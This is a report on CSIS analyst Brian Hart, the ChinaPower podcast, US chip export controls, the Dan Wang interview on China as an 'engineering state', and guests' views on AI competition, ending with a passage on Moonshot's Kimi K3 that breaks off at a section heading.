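# Brian Hart's Podcast Conversations and Interviews on US-China AI and Technology Competition

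## Brian Hart, the ChinaPower podcast and the dispute over chips

Brian Hart works at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a bipartisan, nonprofit policy research organisation in Washington, where he is a fellow and helps to run the China Power Project as its deputy director. He studies Chinese foreign and security policy, China's military and defence industry, Taiwan's security, US-China relations and Chinese technology policy. He also appears on podcasts and in the press as an interviewer, guest and commentator on the rivalry between the two countries. Much of that rivalry now concerns artificial intelligence and the chips it needs.

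Hart has a bachelor's degree in politics and international affairs from Wake Forest University and a master's in China studies and international economics from Johns Hopkins, according to CSIS. Before he joined the project, he did research at the Project 2049 Institute, Trivium China and CSIS's Freeman Chair in China Studies. He is a term member of the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), another think tank.

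Hart is a security analyst who also works on technology, though his short biographies don't always mention it. An older Cipher Brief profile, *Brian Hart*, lists US-China technological competition among his three particular interests. The biography published with a podcast in February 2024 leaves technology out, and his current CSIS biography lists Chinese technology policy last of five fields. The eight latest press items that CSIS lists for him, from February to August 2026, are mostly about Taiwan, the Chinese military, weapons and the Trump-Xi summit, and no headline among them mentions AI or chips.

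The China Power Project tries to measure how powerful China is. Its staff compare China with other countries in five categories (military, economic, technological, social and international image) and publish the results as data and charts, each addressing a question such as how much China really spends on its military. CSIS's *About ChinaPower* states that the site takes no position on where China's rise is heading and that the Carnegie Corporation of New York funds it. CSIS's *China Power Project* lists US-China relations, maritime security and Taiwan among the researchers' other subjects. Bonny Lin, a political scientist who worked at the RAND Corporation and in the Office of the Secretary of Defense, directs the project.

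### The podcast and Hart's part in it

The project's podcast, also called *ChinaPower*, began in 2017. By June 2026 it had reached 228 episodes, or roughly 150 hours of audio, according to its directory listing on Play Podcasts. New episodes come out about every two weeks and usually last about half an hour. A typical episode is an interview with one or two guests, who often have a new book or report to discuss. The project sometimes also releases recordings of its public events, including its annual conference, where two experts argue for and against a proposition.

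Lin is the regular host. CSIS's *ChinaPower* lists the show as "Hosted by Bonny Lin", and CSIS says elsewhere that the project's director hosts it. If that has been true from the start, Bonnie Glaser, the director from 2016 to 2021, hosted the show in its early years.

Hart has appeared on the show in several capacities:

- In February 2024 he was a guest with his colleague Matthew Funaiole. They talked about Hidden Reach, a CSIS initiative that Hart helps to lead, which uses satellite images and other open sources to find Chinese influence that the US press and policymakers have overlooked. Its subjects include Chinese ground stations in South America and civilian research ships that collect intelligence, as the episode notes in Play Podcasts' *ChinaPower* explain.
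- In January 2025 the same pair came back to discuss the Arctic and Antarctic. Hart's part, in the summary from CSIS's *China's Polar Ambitions*, was to explain how China could put its polar research stations to military and intelligence use.
- In September 2025 he was co-host, with Henrietta Levin of the Freeman Chair, of an interview with the writer Dan Wang, which the show shared with Levin's podcast *Pekingology*.
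- In February 2026 the show released an 89-minute recording of an event on Xi Jinping's purges of the Chinese military. Hart was one of six experts who took part.

The Wang interview is the only one of the four in which Hart questions a guest, and the only one about technology competition itself. CSIS's *China's Quest to Engineer the Future* names him as co-host, and Levin introduces him that way in the transcript at StationLM's *China's Quest to Engineer the Future* (2025).

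Four of the show's episodes have AI in the title: *China's Approach to Artificial Intelligence*, with Gregory C. Allen (May 2023); *U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition*, with Jeffrey Ding (2025); *China's Embodied AI*, with William Hannas and Hugh Grant-Chapman (February 2026); and *China's Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Open AI Strategy*, with Ngor Luong (July 2026). CSIS's notes don't name an interviewer for any of them, and its episode list credits only Lin for the last. Lin probably asked the questions in all four, since she is the usual host and CSIS named Hart when he co-hosted. This is an inference from credits, and a recording could prove it wrong, but the notes give no grounds for attributing the questions to Hart, let alone the guests' answers.

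CSIS also credits Hart on two 2026 podcast recordings outside the *ChinaPower* series, one about suspected Chinese intelligence sites in Cuba and one about gallium, a metal that chipmakers use.

### Why AI chips matter

An AI chip is a processor built for the calculations that train and run AI models. The best-known ones come from the US company Nvidia. The recent argument over China centres on two of them, the H20 and the H200. "Compute" usually means the computing power available to train and run models.

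Training a model means repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the numerical weights inside it, until its predictions improve. As a rule of thumb, this takes about six arithmetic operations for each parameter in use and each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. Training a model that uses 100 billion parameters at a time on 10 trillion tokens would therefore take about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. An H200 can do at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision common in training, so a single chip would take some 190 years. Ten thousand chips would take a week at full speed, and in practice two or three weeks. A laboratory with a tenth as many chips can still train the model, but each attempt takes months, so it makes fewer of them.

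Running a finished model takes far less arithmetic per token than training it, about two operations per parameter, but the total grows with every user. It also takes a lot of memory. Kimi K3, which the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI unveiled in July 2026, has 2.7 trillion parameters, according to Fortune (2026). At one byte each, they fill 2,700 gigabytes. An H200 chip holds 141 gigabytes, so one working copy of the model would need about twenty chips just to store its parameters. Three days after the launch, Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions because demand had exceeded its computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*.

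People argue about particular chips because training a model and running it require different things from a chip. The H20 has only about a seventh of the H200's peak arithmetic speed, which makes it a poor chip for training. But it moves data in and out of memory nearly as fast, and memory speed often limits how fast a model runs once it is in use. A rule based only on arithmetic speed will therefore allow a chip that is quite good at running models for customers.

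### The controls from 2022 to 2026

Export controls are government rules that ban the sale of certain goods or technology abroad or require a licence for it. In the US, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the ones that apply to chips. On 7 October 2022 it issued its first broad rules on AI chips for China. Exporters now needed a licence to ship chips above a performance threshold, or much of the equipment for making advanced chips, to China, and BIS would normally refuse to grant one. *ChinaPower* released an episode on the rules within three weeks, with the CSIS economists Emily Benson and Gerard DiPippo as guests.

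The 2022 threshold combined how fast a chip calculates with how fast it exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which kept most of the calculating speed of its best products but slowed the link between chips enough to stay legal. In October 2023 BIS replaced the test on the link with limits on total processing power and on processing power relative to chip size. The change blocked the A800 and H800, and Nvidia then designed the H20 to stay within the new limits.

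US policy on chip exports reversed more than once in 2025. On 13 January, a week before it left office, the Biden administration published a framework that would have extended licensing for AI chips to most of the world. CSIS's *AI Diffusion Framework* (2025), an emergency episode from that day, discussed it. "Diffusion" here means the spread of AI technology across borders, while in Ding's work it means the spread of a technology from the firms that invent it to the rest of an economy. The Trump administration abandoned the framework in May. In April it had told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the H20 in China, which amounted to a ban. In July it said it would grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of its revenue from those sales.

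President Trump went further in December 2025, saying the US would allow sales of the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% going to the US government. BIS put this into a rule in January 2026. It would now consider each licence application for such chips on its merits, rather than presume refusal. The conditions included independent testing in the US and a cap on volume tied to Nvidia's US sales.

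By then it was unclear how much China wanted to buy. In 2025 Chinese officials had urged companies to avoid the H20 chip, and guests on ChinaTalk, a podcast on Chinese technology and policy, were already being asked why China talked as if it did not want it. Reports of a Chinese ban on Nvidia chips followed, and *Is China Done with Nvidia's AI Chips?*, an episode of a second CSIS show, the *AI Policy Podcast*, discussed them. When the January 2026 rule came out, the same podcast's *The Future of Nvidia's H200 in China* covered both Washington's decision to license the H200 and Beijing's decision to block its import.

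All of these rules concern chips that cross a border. A Chinese company can also rent time on chips in a foreign data centre, for example in Malaysia, without importing any. The US rule of November 2026 on remote access to compute concerns such rentals.

### The case for the controls and the case against

Supporters of the controls argue that because China cannot yet make AI chips as good as Nvidia's, or as many of them, each chip the US withholds leaves China's laboratories and military with less compute and prolongs the American lead. Chris McGuire, who worked on technology and national security at the National Security Council under President Biden, made this case in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, where he discussed signs that the controls are working and why Huawei, China's main rival to Nvidia, cannot catch up.

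Opponents think the controls speed up the Chinese chip development they are meant to hold back. They argue that a ban leaves Chinese chipmakers without a strong foreign competitor in their home market and gives Beijing more reason to spend on technological self-reliance, its aim of making key technologies at home so that other countries cannot cut them off. US firms also lose revenue that would have paid for their next designs, while Chinese firms still get some of the compute through smuggling and rented servers.

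An episode of CFR's podcast *The President's Inbox*, also with McGuire as guest, framed the dispute as a question of whether the controls sustain the US lead or unintentionally speed up Chinese innovation. They could easily do both over different periods, because a shortage of chips affects a laboratory this year, while a new chip industry takes many years to build. People who expect the next few years of AI development to be decisive therefore tend to favour the controls. The title of a later CFR conversation between McGuire and Sebastian Mallaby, *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates*, goes on to say that chip bans "Aren't Working", which suggests that the sceptics had made some headway by 2026. The title alone doesn't show that the bans are failing, though, and McGuire is one of the policy's better-known defenders.

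Kimi K3 provides evidence for both sides of the dispute. Moonshot said that the model performed "competitively" with Anthropic's Fable 5, then the most advanced widely available model, and Fortune judged that it further narrowed the gap between Chinese and American models. This counts against the expectation that nearly four years of controls would keep Chinese laboratories well behind. Yet Moonshot could not serve the customers it attracted, which is roughly what one would expect from a shortage of chips. Popular launches have overwhelmed American companies too, so this is weak evidence about the controls. K3 is also an open-weight model, which means that Moonshot publishes the trained parameters and others can download, run and adapt it. Scientific American argues that this turns other companies' computing power into an advantage for Moonshot. Export controls do not stop a firm in Europe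 or the US from running K3 on Nvidia chips that Moonshot itself could not buy.

China's reluctance to buy weakens one of the main arguments against export controls, that selling the H20 and H200 would keep Chinese companies dependent on American hardware. That argument holds only if Beijing lets those companies buy the chips, and in January 2026 it did not. Beijing may have been bargaining or protecting Huawei's orders, and its position could change. But if China does intend to do without Nvidia, the more important question is what it needs to make its own chips. When the H20 was the issue, Chris Miller, who wrote a history of the chip industry, and Lennart Heim of RAND discussed on ChinaTalk whether selling China chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip, might matter even more than selling it Nvidia's chips.

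## The 2025 interview with Dan Wang on China as an engineering state

Hart and Henrietta Levin interviewed the technology analyst Dan Wang about his book *Breakneck: China's Quest to Engineer the Future* (2025) in the joint *Pekingology* and *ChinaPower* episode of 4 September 2025. A main subject of the book is how China learned to make things it once bought from abroad. Wang is a research fellow at Stanford's Hoover History Lab. According to CSIS, he covered Chinese technology for the research firm Gavekal Dragonomics from 2017 to 2023, first from Hong Kong and then from Beijing and Shanghai.

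Wang calls China an "engineering state", a country whose leaders try to build or engineer their way out of problems. He contrasts it with America's "lawyerly society". He says China takes a sledgehammer to physical and social problems, while America uses a gavel to block almost everything, good and bad. The name comes from the leaders' education. Wang told Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy that, at various points in the recent past, all of China's most senior leaders had engineering degrees, in fields such as hydraulic and electrical engineering.

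Wang explains the American side partly through history. In ChinaTalk's *Dan Wang on Modern China*, he argues that the US was also an engineering society in the 1950s, and that it built highways through city neighbourhoods and sprayed too many pesticides. In his account, books such as Robert Caro's *The Power Broker* and Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* turned people against this, and the lawyerly society grew out of the reaction. The CSIS interview left out most of this history because the hosts chose to focus on China.

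### Which questions were Hart's

The transcript of the CSIS episode is machine-generated and doesn't label the speakers. Only the greeting and closing thanks are certainly Hart's, because the speaker addresses Levin by name in both. Levin says at the start that she and Hart both loved *Breakneck*. At the end, Hart mentions that he listened to it as an audiobook and recommends an article Wang wrote with Arthur Kroeber, the founder of Dragonomics.

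Hart probably asked the four consecutive questions on the cost of Chinese construction, manufacturing skill, basic science and consumer technology. They suit his show's subject, Chinese power, and three of them begin with "Yeah", as his greeting does. No later question begins that way. Levin almost certainly asked how Wang came to study China, since the speaker says this is how "we" open *Pekingology*. She probably also asked about monumental building, population policy, zero-Covid and ideology, which are closer to her show's subject, how the party governs. Either host could have asked the two questions on self-sufficiency and on advice for the two governments. Anyone who knows the two voices could settle most of this by listening to the recording.

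### What the building costs

Wang's interest in China began in 2016, when Kroeber told him over lunch about Made in China 2025, a state programme for industries such as electric vehicle batteries, high-voltage transmission and memory chips. Wang was working in Silicon Valley and found this more exciting than the cryptocurrencies and online platforms around him.

The first question about the book, probably from Levin, was about the party's preference for monumental projects. She cited the book's observation that China has many public toilets but only sometimes toilet paper. Wang replied that some toilets now scan a visitor's face before dispensing any. He described a tradition of building that runs from the imperial Grand Canal to the Three Gorges Dam, and said the state builds such projects largely for political prestige.

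In the first question that is probably his, Hart said that this monumentalism is very expensive, that China often builds without much regard for profit, and that some Chinese scholars now think the high-speed rail network is overbuilt. He then asked whether this was a long-term disadvantage in competition with the US, where companies are often "hyper-focused on profitability". This was the closest he came to challenging the Chinese model, though he didn't say what he thought the answer was.

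Wang largely accepted the premise. Guizhou, China's fourth-poorest province, has about 11 airports and 45 of the world's tallest bridges, and the bonds for many of the bridges cannot be repaid. But he thought overbuilding also gives a country reserves for a crisis. He said China's supply system kept working through severe lockdowns in 2020, while Americans ran short of furniture, groceries and protective equipment. Overstaffed state firms make less profit, but they preserve skills the country may need later.

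### Process knowledge, and a county that makes guitars

The interviewer, probably Hart, then turned to technology competition and asked Wang to explain "process knowledge", which the book treats as pivotal to China's rise. Wang divides technology into tools and equipment, written instructions such as patents and blueprints, and the practical experience of people who know how to do the work. He compares these to a kitchen, a recipe and a cook, and says that someone with a superb kitchen and an exquisite recipe may still be unable to make breakfast.

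Process knowledge spreads when people change jobs. In Wang's example, a worker in Shenzhen makes Apple phones for a year, then Huawei phones, and in the third year starts a battery company. Moving between jobs like this requires many factories close together. China has more than a hundred million manufacturing workers, about eight times as many as the US, according to a passage of the book that Econlib quotes. Wang told the hosts that US manufacturing had lost about a million workers since 2008, along with much of their knowledge.

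Guizhou's guitar industry shows how this can work. In Sinica Podcast's *The Engineering State and the Lawyerly Society*, Wang describes cycling through the province in 2021 and seeing giant model guitars on a hill and on the street lights. He later learned that he had ridden through what he calls the largest guitar-making hub in the world. In the 1990s many people left Guizhou to work in export factories in coastal Guangdong, and a good number happened to end up in a guitar factory. Their home county's government noticed and offered infrastructure and tax breaks to those who would come back and make guitars there. Many did, partly because they missed the food. Most of the guitars they make are at the cheaper end of the market.

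The guitars are good evidence for process knowledge. The county had no guitar tradition to build on, so the skill must have arrived with the workers. They're weaker evidence for the engineering state, because no planner chose guitars and officials came in only after migrants had learned the trade elsewhere. Wang calls it a "big happy accident". American states and towns also offer employers tax breaks and roads, so Guizhou's advantage over many of them was a large group of people who already knew the work.

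The next questioner, also probably Hart, assumed that China had historically lagged behind the US in fundamental science and was now investing heavily in it. He asked whether China could close the gap, and whether it would then care less about process knowledge. Wang thought this was a false choice, because research and production strengthen each other. He said Chinese researchers already lead in parts of materials science, chemistry, mathematics and computer science, although American universities keep a decisive edge overall. He was less sure that the US was fixing its own weakness, which is production.

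### Chips, AI and self-reliance

AI came up only once in the 36-minute episode, in Wang's answer to a question about e-commerce. The interviewer, probably Hart, asked how China may have come to have the world's most innovative e-commerce when Xi Jinping prefers heavy industry to the "virtual economy" of social media and online shopping. Wang said that China has strong entrepreneurs as well as a strong state, and that the state's record in industrial policy is "decidedly mixed". His first example was BYD, the leading maker of electric vehicles, which is an entrepreneurial firm rather than a state-owned carmaker. His second was DeepSeek, the AI company that grew out of a hedge fund in Hangzhou. He said the state had put a lot of effort into leading in AI, but DeepSeek succeeded at some distance from Beijing, and officials tried to get close to it only afterwards.

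That answer complicates his thesis. If private firms produced China's best-known successes in cars and AI, partly because the state left them alone, then engineers in government can't be the main reason for those successes. Those engineers may still have supplied the power, ports and trained graduates, but nobody asked Wang how much weight to give each.

Wang discussed chips when asked about "completionism", his word for Xi's wish to have China make everything. A Chinese minister once boasted that the country produces something in every industrial category in the United Nations' statistics. Wang thinks Xi wants China to need little from foreigners, as the Qing dynasty imagined it did. To get there, he said, China must first break "the American stranglehold on semiconductors" and the Western one on aviation, and end its dependence on others in fields such as biotechnology.

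The next question was about fertility. Neither host asked about export controls, Nvidia or compute, although Nvidia's H20 deal with the US government was only weeks old. The episode therefore doesn't show what Hart or Wang thinks of the controls.

The idea of process knowledge could support both tight export controls on chipmaking equipment and considerable doubt about how long any controls will hold. Washington can withhold a machine or a design, but it can't take back skill that Chinese workers already have. However, skill at assembling phones doesn't turn into skill at making advanced chips without long practice, and Chinese engineers can't practise on machines their employers can't buy.

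Wang's critics have pressed him harder on AI elsewhere. Grenville reports in *China vs America* that the economist Tyler Cowen expects America's lead in AI to be decisive and regards the country's poor infrastructure as a minor irritation. Wang thinks a country that can't manufacture enough remains too vulnerable, whatever its software can do, and China's embargo on rare earths is the obvious example.

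### When the state engineers people

Questions on social policy, probably Levin's, took up much of the second half. She began with the party's campaign to raise the birth rate and noted that since 2022 the Politburo, the party's top body of about two dozen people, has had no women. Wang said that officials who once enforced the one-child policy now promote births. In one case he had read about, a married woman's parents had asked her once about having children, while the local committee had asked six times. The state could prevent births through forced sterilisation and abortion, but it is finding it much harder to increase them.

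*Breakneck* calls the one-child policy "one of the most searing indictments of the engineering state", in a passage that UTS's *How China gets things done leaving the US in the dust* (2026) quotes. Wang objects there that the planners saw people as aggregates to manipulate, not as individuals with wishes of their own. On ChinaTalk he cited an official count of more than 300 million abortions and scholarly estimates of about 40 million missing girls. He added that demographers still disagree about how many births the policy prevented. Some think it was brutal and failed even by an engineer's standard, because it barely changed the birth rate.

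An interviewer, probably Levin, then asked how an engineering state had arrived at zero-Covid and why it dropped the policy so suddenly. Wang said that China suppressed whistleblowers early on, but then held the virus down in 2020 with quarantines and contact tracing, and restaurants began to reopen that spring. In 2022 the Omicron variant spread too easily for these measures to work, but the state pursued them even harder. Engineers "are unable really to change direction", he said, until they reverse completely, as Beijing did when it gave up the policy within about a week at the end of that year.

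Wang was then asked why, if Chinese logistics were so good, people locked in their flats in Shanghai went hungry. This was a weak point in what he had told Hart about resilience. Wang said that the order had come from Beijing with little notice, and that neighbourhood committees, whose members had mostly met to gossip, drink tea and play mahjong, suddenly had to deliver food to thousands of people. Spare factories and trucks evidently don't help much if nobody has planned local delivery.

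Wang was asked about ideology, which fits awkwardly with the idea of engineers as practical problem-solvers. He said the party still runs on campaigns and slogans that tell its roughly hundred million members what to do. Asked last for his advice to the two governments, he said he would like the US to be 20% more engineering-minded, so that it can build housing, transit and weapons, and China to be 50% more lawyerly, so that people needn't fear for their businesses, writing or homes. Conversations with Tyler's *Dan Wang on What China and America Can Learn from Each Other* raises the concern, which neither CSIS host mentioned, that more law in China might simply give the state new tools of oppression.

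### Do engineers explain it?

The most damaging objection is that China kept building rapidly as engineers became less common among its leaders. Wu (2025), in *Engineers, Lawyers, and the Costs of ‘Building’*, cites a count by the China analyst Jonathon Sine showing that engineers made up 70% of the Politburo in 2002, 20% in 2017 and 33% in 2022. Yet China opened most of its first 25,000 kilometres of high-speed railway between 2008 and 2017, while their share was falling. If the leaders' training were driving construction, one would expect it to have slowed at least somewhat.

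Wang has partly conceded the point. On ChinaTalk, he said one can question whether Xi is really an engineer, since Xi has a degree in chemical engineering but also a doctorate in Marxist economics. Wang can still appeal to a longer tradition, since *Empire of Engineers* (Wang, 2025) traces the engineering habit back to imperial times. But the officials of imperial China qualified by mastering the Confucian classics. If they built canals and walls on a grand scale, the habit doesn't depend on engineering degrees.

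The American half of Wang's argument has the same problem. The blog Applied Cartography points out that lawyers dominated the cabinet and Congress as much as they do today during the Second World War, when US industry and government worked together most closely. Wang's better evidence is about the wider society. Chinese students are much more likely than Americans to study engineering, and the number of American lawyers rose enormously between 1970 and 2020, as Noahpinion's *Book Review* notes, also drawing on Sine. The rise in lawyers fits his account of a reaction after the 1950s, but it could as easily have resulted from new laws as caused them.

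Wu instead attributes China's speed to its institutions. Local officials are promoted for producing growth, can assemble land quickly, and can borrow through state-backed credit, while residents who object have little chance of winning in court. This explanation is stronger because it accounts for the unpaid bridge bonds as well as the bridges, and it holds even if the Politburo's mix of degrees changes. It doesn't affect the argument about process knowledge, which concerns workers and factories and would hold whoever was in charge.

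There is a similar dispute about the social policies. The Wire's *Breakneck* argues that the Chinese state is brutal because it is a dictatorship, whatever its leaders studied. Wang does acknowledge the dictatorship, describing the party as a "Leninist Technocracy with Grand Opera Characteristics". But he explains zero-Covid mostly by the engineers' temperament, which has to account for both why the party would not change course and why it then did so in a week. At least the first has a simpler explanation, which is that no one could lawfully stop the policy.

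Wu also accuses Wang of romanticising China by treating its abuses as episodes in a generally admirable story. This is partly unfair. Wang told Hart and Levin that both countries are "always wrong" and that nobody should copy either. On the podcast Search Engine, he said that Chinese construction was often wasteful and that he hoped the US would learn nothing from it. Wu is more convincing about what the book leaves out, above all the mass internment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang, which is surely social engineering. Xinjiang didn't come up in the CSIS interview either.

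## What ChinaPower's guests said about AI and export controls

Four *ChinaPower* episodes between 2023 and 2026 dealt directly with AI. The views expressed on them are the guests', not Hart's or CSIS's. This report attributes a question to Hart only where a recording or transcript shows him asking it, so it attributes none of the questions on these episodes to him. The guests differ over what the United States and China are competing for. Gregory Allen talked mostly about chips and the machines that make them, Jeffrey Ding about how widely an economy uses AI, and the 2026 guests about robots and open-weight models.

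### Allen on chips and chipmaking equipment

Allen's episode came out in May 2023, seven months after the first broad US controls. He ran CSIS's centre for AI and had earlier directed strategy and policy at the Pentagon's Joint AI Center. According to CSIS, he described AI production as a series of stages, some of which need much more computing than others. Roughly, a developer collects data, trains a model on it and then runs the model for users. Preparing data takes comparatively little computing, so chip controls most affect training and large-scale use.

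Allen said China had responded to the controls by acquiring foreign technology and evading the restrictions, among other measures. But he thought chipmaking equipment was central, and China could not yet make it. This shortage is harder to get around than a shortage of chips, which are small enough to smuggle. An advanced lithography machine, which prints circuits onto silicon, weighs many tonnes and needs the manufacturer's engineers to keep it running.

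Later evidence mostly supports him. Huawei relies on the Chinese manufacturer SMIC to make its Ascend AI chips, and SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, found that SMIC's yields, the share of chips that work, were poor. It attributed this to an immature process, export controls and the size of the chips. One defect can ruin a chip, and larger chips are more likely to have one. In the simplest model, the yield is e^(−DA), where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the chip's area. With 0.2 defects per square centimetre, 82% of one-square-centimetre phone chips would work, but only 30% of six-square-centimetre AI chips. SMIC therefore had a commercial reason to give most of its capacity to phones.

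The shortage of equipment slows Huawei but hasn't stopped it. SemiAnalysis put Huawei's shipments at 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025, a rise of almost 60%. In mid-2026, a researcher at a large Chinese technology company still described Chinese AI chips as a generation or two behind Nvidia's and backordered for months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*.

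### Ding on diffusion

Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, discussed his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* on the show in March 2025. He thinks which country leads depends more on how widely technology spreads through its whole economy than on who makes the next breakthrough.

The book draws on the late nineteenth century, when Germany led in chemicals, then the most advanced science-based industry, but the US became the leading economy. Ding argues that this happened because the US trained many ordinary mechanical engineers, who could use new machine tools in one industry after another. If AI is a similarly general technology, a country needs many competent engineers more than it needs a few brilliant ones.

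On that measure he preferred America's position. According to CSIS's summary, he said that China put innovation first and neglected broad technical education, while more American institutions met a baseline of quality in training. He advised Washington to concentrate on "running fast" rather than on restricting China's access to technology. He also recommended that it open more training sites for AI engineers, support public-private partnerships and help small and medium-sized firms use AI.

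The available figures on AI use support Ding's theory. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026) cites a Microsoft estimate that 28.3% of people in the US used AI in the second half of 2025, against 16.3% in China, though Microsoft's coverage of China was weaker. It also cites a RAND finding that American models received 93% of visits to the world's leading chatbot sites in August 2025. However, these figures mostly cover people typing into chatbots, while Ding's theory is about productivity, which can also come from uses that produce no web visits, such as a factory running its own inspection model.

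His description of Chinese priorities has held up less well. Five months after the episode, China's State Council issued its "AI+" plan, which makes adoption across industry, science and public services the central aim of AI policy. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* describes a Chinese bet that industry-specific models will bring benefits sooner than frontier models, the most capable ones available. Beijing has in effect adopted Ding's goal, but the plan doesn't show that China has the engineers to reach it or that AI use has spread.

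### Hannas and Grant-Chapman on embodied AI

In February 2026 the show discussed embodied AI, which senses and acts in the physical world, for example in robots. The guests were William Hannas, a former CIA officer who is lead analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and Hugh Grant-Chapman, a fellow in CSIS's economics programme. Hannas brought his report on embodied AI as a path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), and Grant-Chapman brought a CSIS report on whether China leads in robotics. According to CSIS, they discussed why Chinese researchers consider embodied AI a critical route to advanced intelligence and how Beijing is promoting it.

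The researchers' case starts from a supposed weakness of language models, which is that they learn about the world from descriptions of it. Mu-ming Poo, a neuroscientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, argues that such models must interact with physical things to develop a "world model", an internal picture of how things behave. In a study that Luong summarises, researchers at Tsinghua University describe how this might work. A language model takes in words, images and sound, breaks a task into steps and turns the steps into movements. The robot then acts, and the result corrects the model's predictions. For example, a robot that crushes a paper cup by gripping it too hard gains information that few texts contain.

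Luong, citing earlier work by Hannas, points out that the term translated as "general AI" in Chinese documents refers to broadly capable systems, which need not match human intelligence. Some Chinese support for "general" AI is therefore support for useful factory software, and not all Chinese laboratories are enthusiastic about robots. But Tsinghua researchers published 43 papers on embodied AI between 2022 and September 2025, and the university had established 18 companies in the field by 2025.

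This is still unproven as a theory of intelligence. The strongest models so far, including Chinese ones, learned mainly from text, code, images and video. Robots also gather experience slowly because they have to do it in real time, while the internet's text already exists. The theory is more plausible as a claim about robots, which surely need practice handling objects.

The robotic route still relies on language models. Shanghai AI Lab built a robot-control system by adapting a small model from Alibaba's Qwen family. This saved the robotics team the cost of repeating the original training, but someone had to pay for that training first.

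### Luong's two loops

Ngor Luong is a policy analyst at the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. She joined the show in July 2026 to discuss Kimi K3 and China's open AI strategy. CSIS notes that she appeared in a personal capacity. Her framework comes from a paper she published in March, before K3 existed.

"Open" in this debate usually means open-weight, and the developer may keep the training data and much of the code private. James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford, warned in Scientific American that users of an open-weight model may not know what is in it.

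The first loop is digital. A Chinese laboratory publishes a model, outside developers download and adapt it, other laboratories build on the results, and the better models attract more users. Low prices also help attract users. In January 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 cost $1.20 per million tokens and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cost $4.81, though both had the same score on one capability index. Luong reports that in August 2025 Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. By the end of that year, developers had made more than 100,000 variants of Qwen.

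The most downloaded model there in late 2025 was a small video-captioning model that TikTok's parent, ByteDance, had adapted from Alibaba's Qwen, a good example of one company building on another's work. Download counts are weaker evidence that Alibaba benefits in return, because it doesn't necessarily learn anything from a variant that helps, say, a dentist's office.

The second loop involves factories, warehouses and robots. A company uses a model in its operations, then improves the model with the data this produces so that it can do more of the work. Luong's example is a factory in Guangdong where AI inspects products through high-definition cameras. The system cut the equipment repair rate by 20% and saved the factory a little over a million yuan a year, or about $140,000. That is modest for one factory, but such savings could add up across China's many factories. If Dan Wang is right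 about practical skill, their workers would learn from the process too.

Small models connect the two loops. An inspection system doesn't need a frontier model's broad abilities, so a firm can take a small open-weight model, fine-tune it on images from its own production line and run it on modest hardware. Luong cites Nvidia researchers who estimate that small models cost 10 to 30 times less than frontier ones for the routine parts of automated work. She concludes that export controls, which restrict the chips used to train frontier models, have little effect on the second loop.

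That conclusion seems right about individual factories, since the controls were never likely to stop one from running a small model. It is doubtful that many separate factories add up to a national advantage, because their data would have to reach someone who can use them together. Tang Jie, a founder of the Chinese AI company Z.ai, complained in 2025 that the country's good data were "fragmented and scattered". Beijing has set up a data registry and lets companies count data as assets on their balance sheets, but this may make companies less willing to share their production data. Manufacturers in Germany or Japan can also download Qwen, so the first loop gives them the same starting model, and China's remaining advantage is the number of its factories.

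### Kimi K3

Kimi K3 is the best test so far of what these guests said. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, released the model on 16 July 2026, according to a report by the British and American government testing bodies, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The launch post, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), lists 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot published the weights on 27 July, as it had promised.

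K3 uses only a small part of its parameters for each token. Most of the model consists of 896 sub-networks called experts, and each token goes to 16 of them. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card lists 104 billion parameters in use per token. At two operations per parameter, that's about 208 billion operations, compared with 5.6 trillion if the model used all its parameters. But the next token may need different experts, so the whole model has to stay in memory. The published file takes up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*) because Moonshot stores most parameters in about half a byte each. Twelve H200 chips could barely hold it, and Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips for serving it.

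A model like this suits the H20, with its fast memory and slow arithmetic, and Moonshot reportedly runs K3 on H20s.

How close K3 came to the frontier depends on the test. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) went further than Moonshot, which ranked K3 behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall in its own post. In Moonshot's results, K3 scored 91.2 on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, ahead of Fable 5 (88.0) and Sol (90.4). On CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems, it scored 23.4, behind Fable 5 (28.6) and Sol (32.3).

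The gap was much wider in hacking. UK AISI and CAISI asked models to exploit 41 real flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. The best models managed to run arbitrary code in 20 cases on average, while K3 never did. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average and the best American models reached 28.5. The testers, who had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, called the results preliminary.

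Estimates of the general gap vary just as much. In April, the same American body tested DeepSeek V4, another Chinese model, and put it about eight months behind the US frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the gap at two to three months, down from a previous 12 to 14 months. It is hard to be more precise about July 2026 than to say that Chinese models are a few months behind, and further behind in some fields.

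### Which chips trained it

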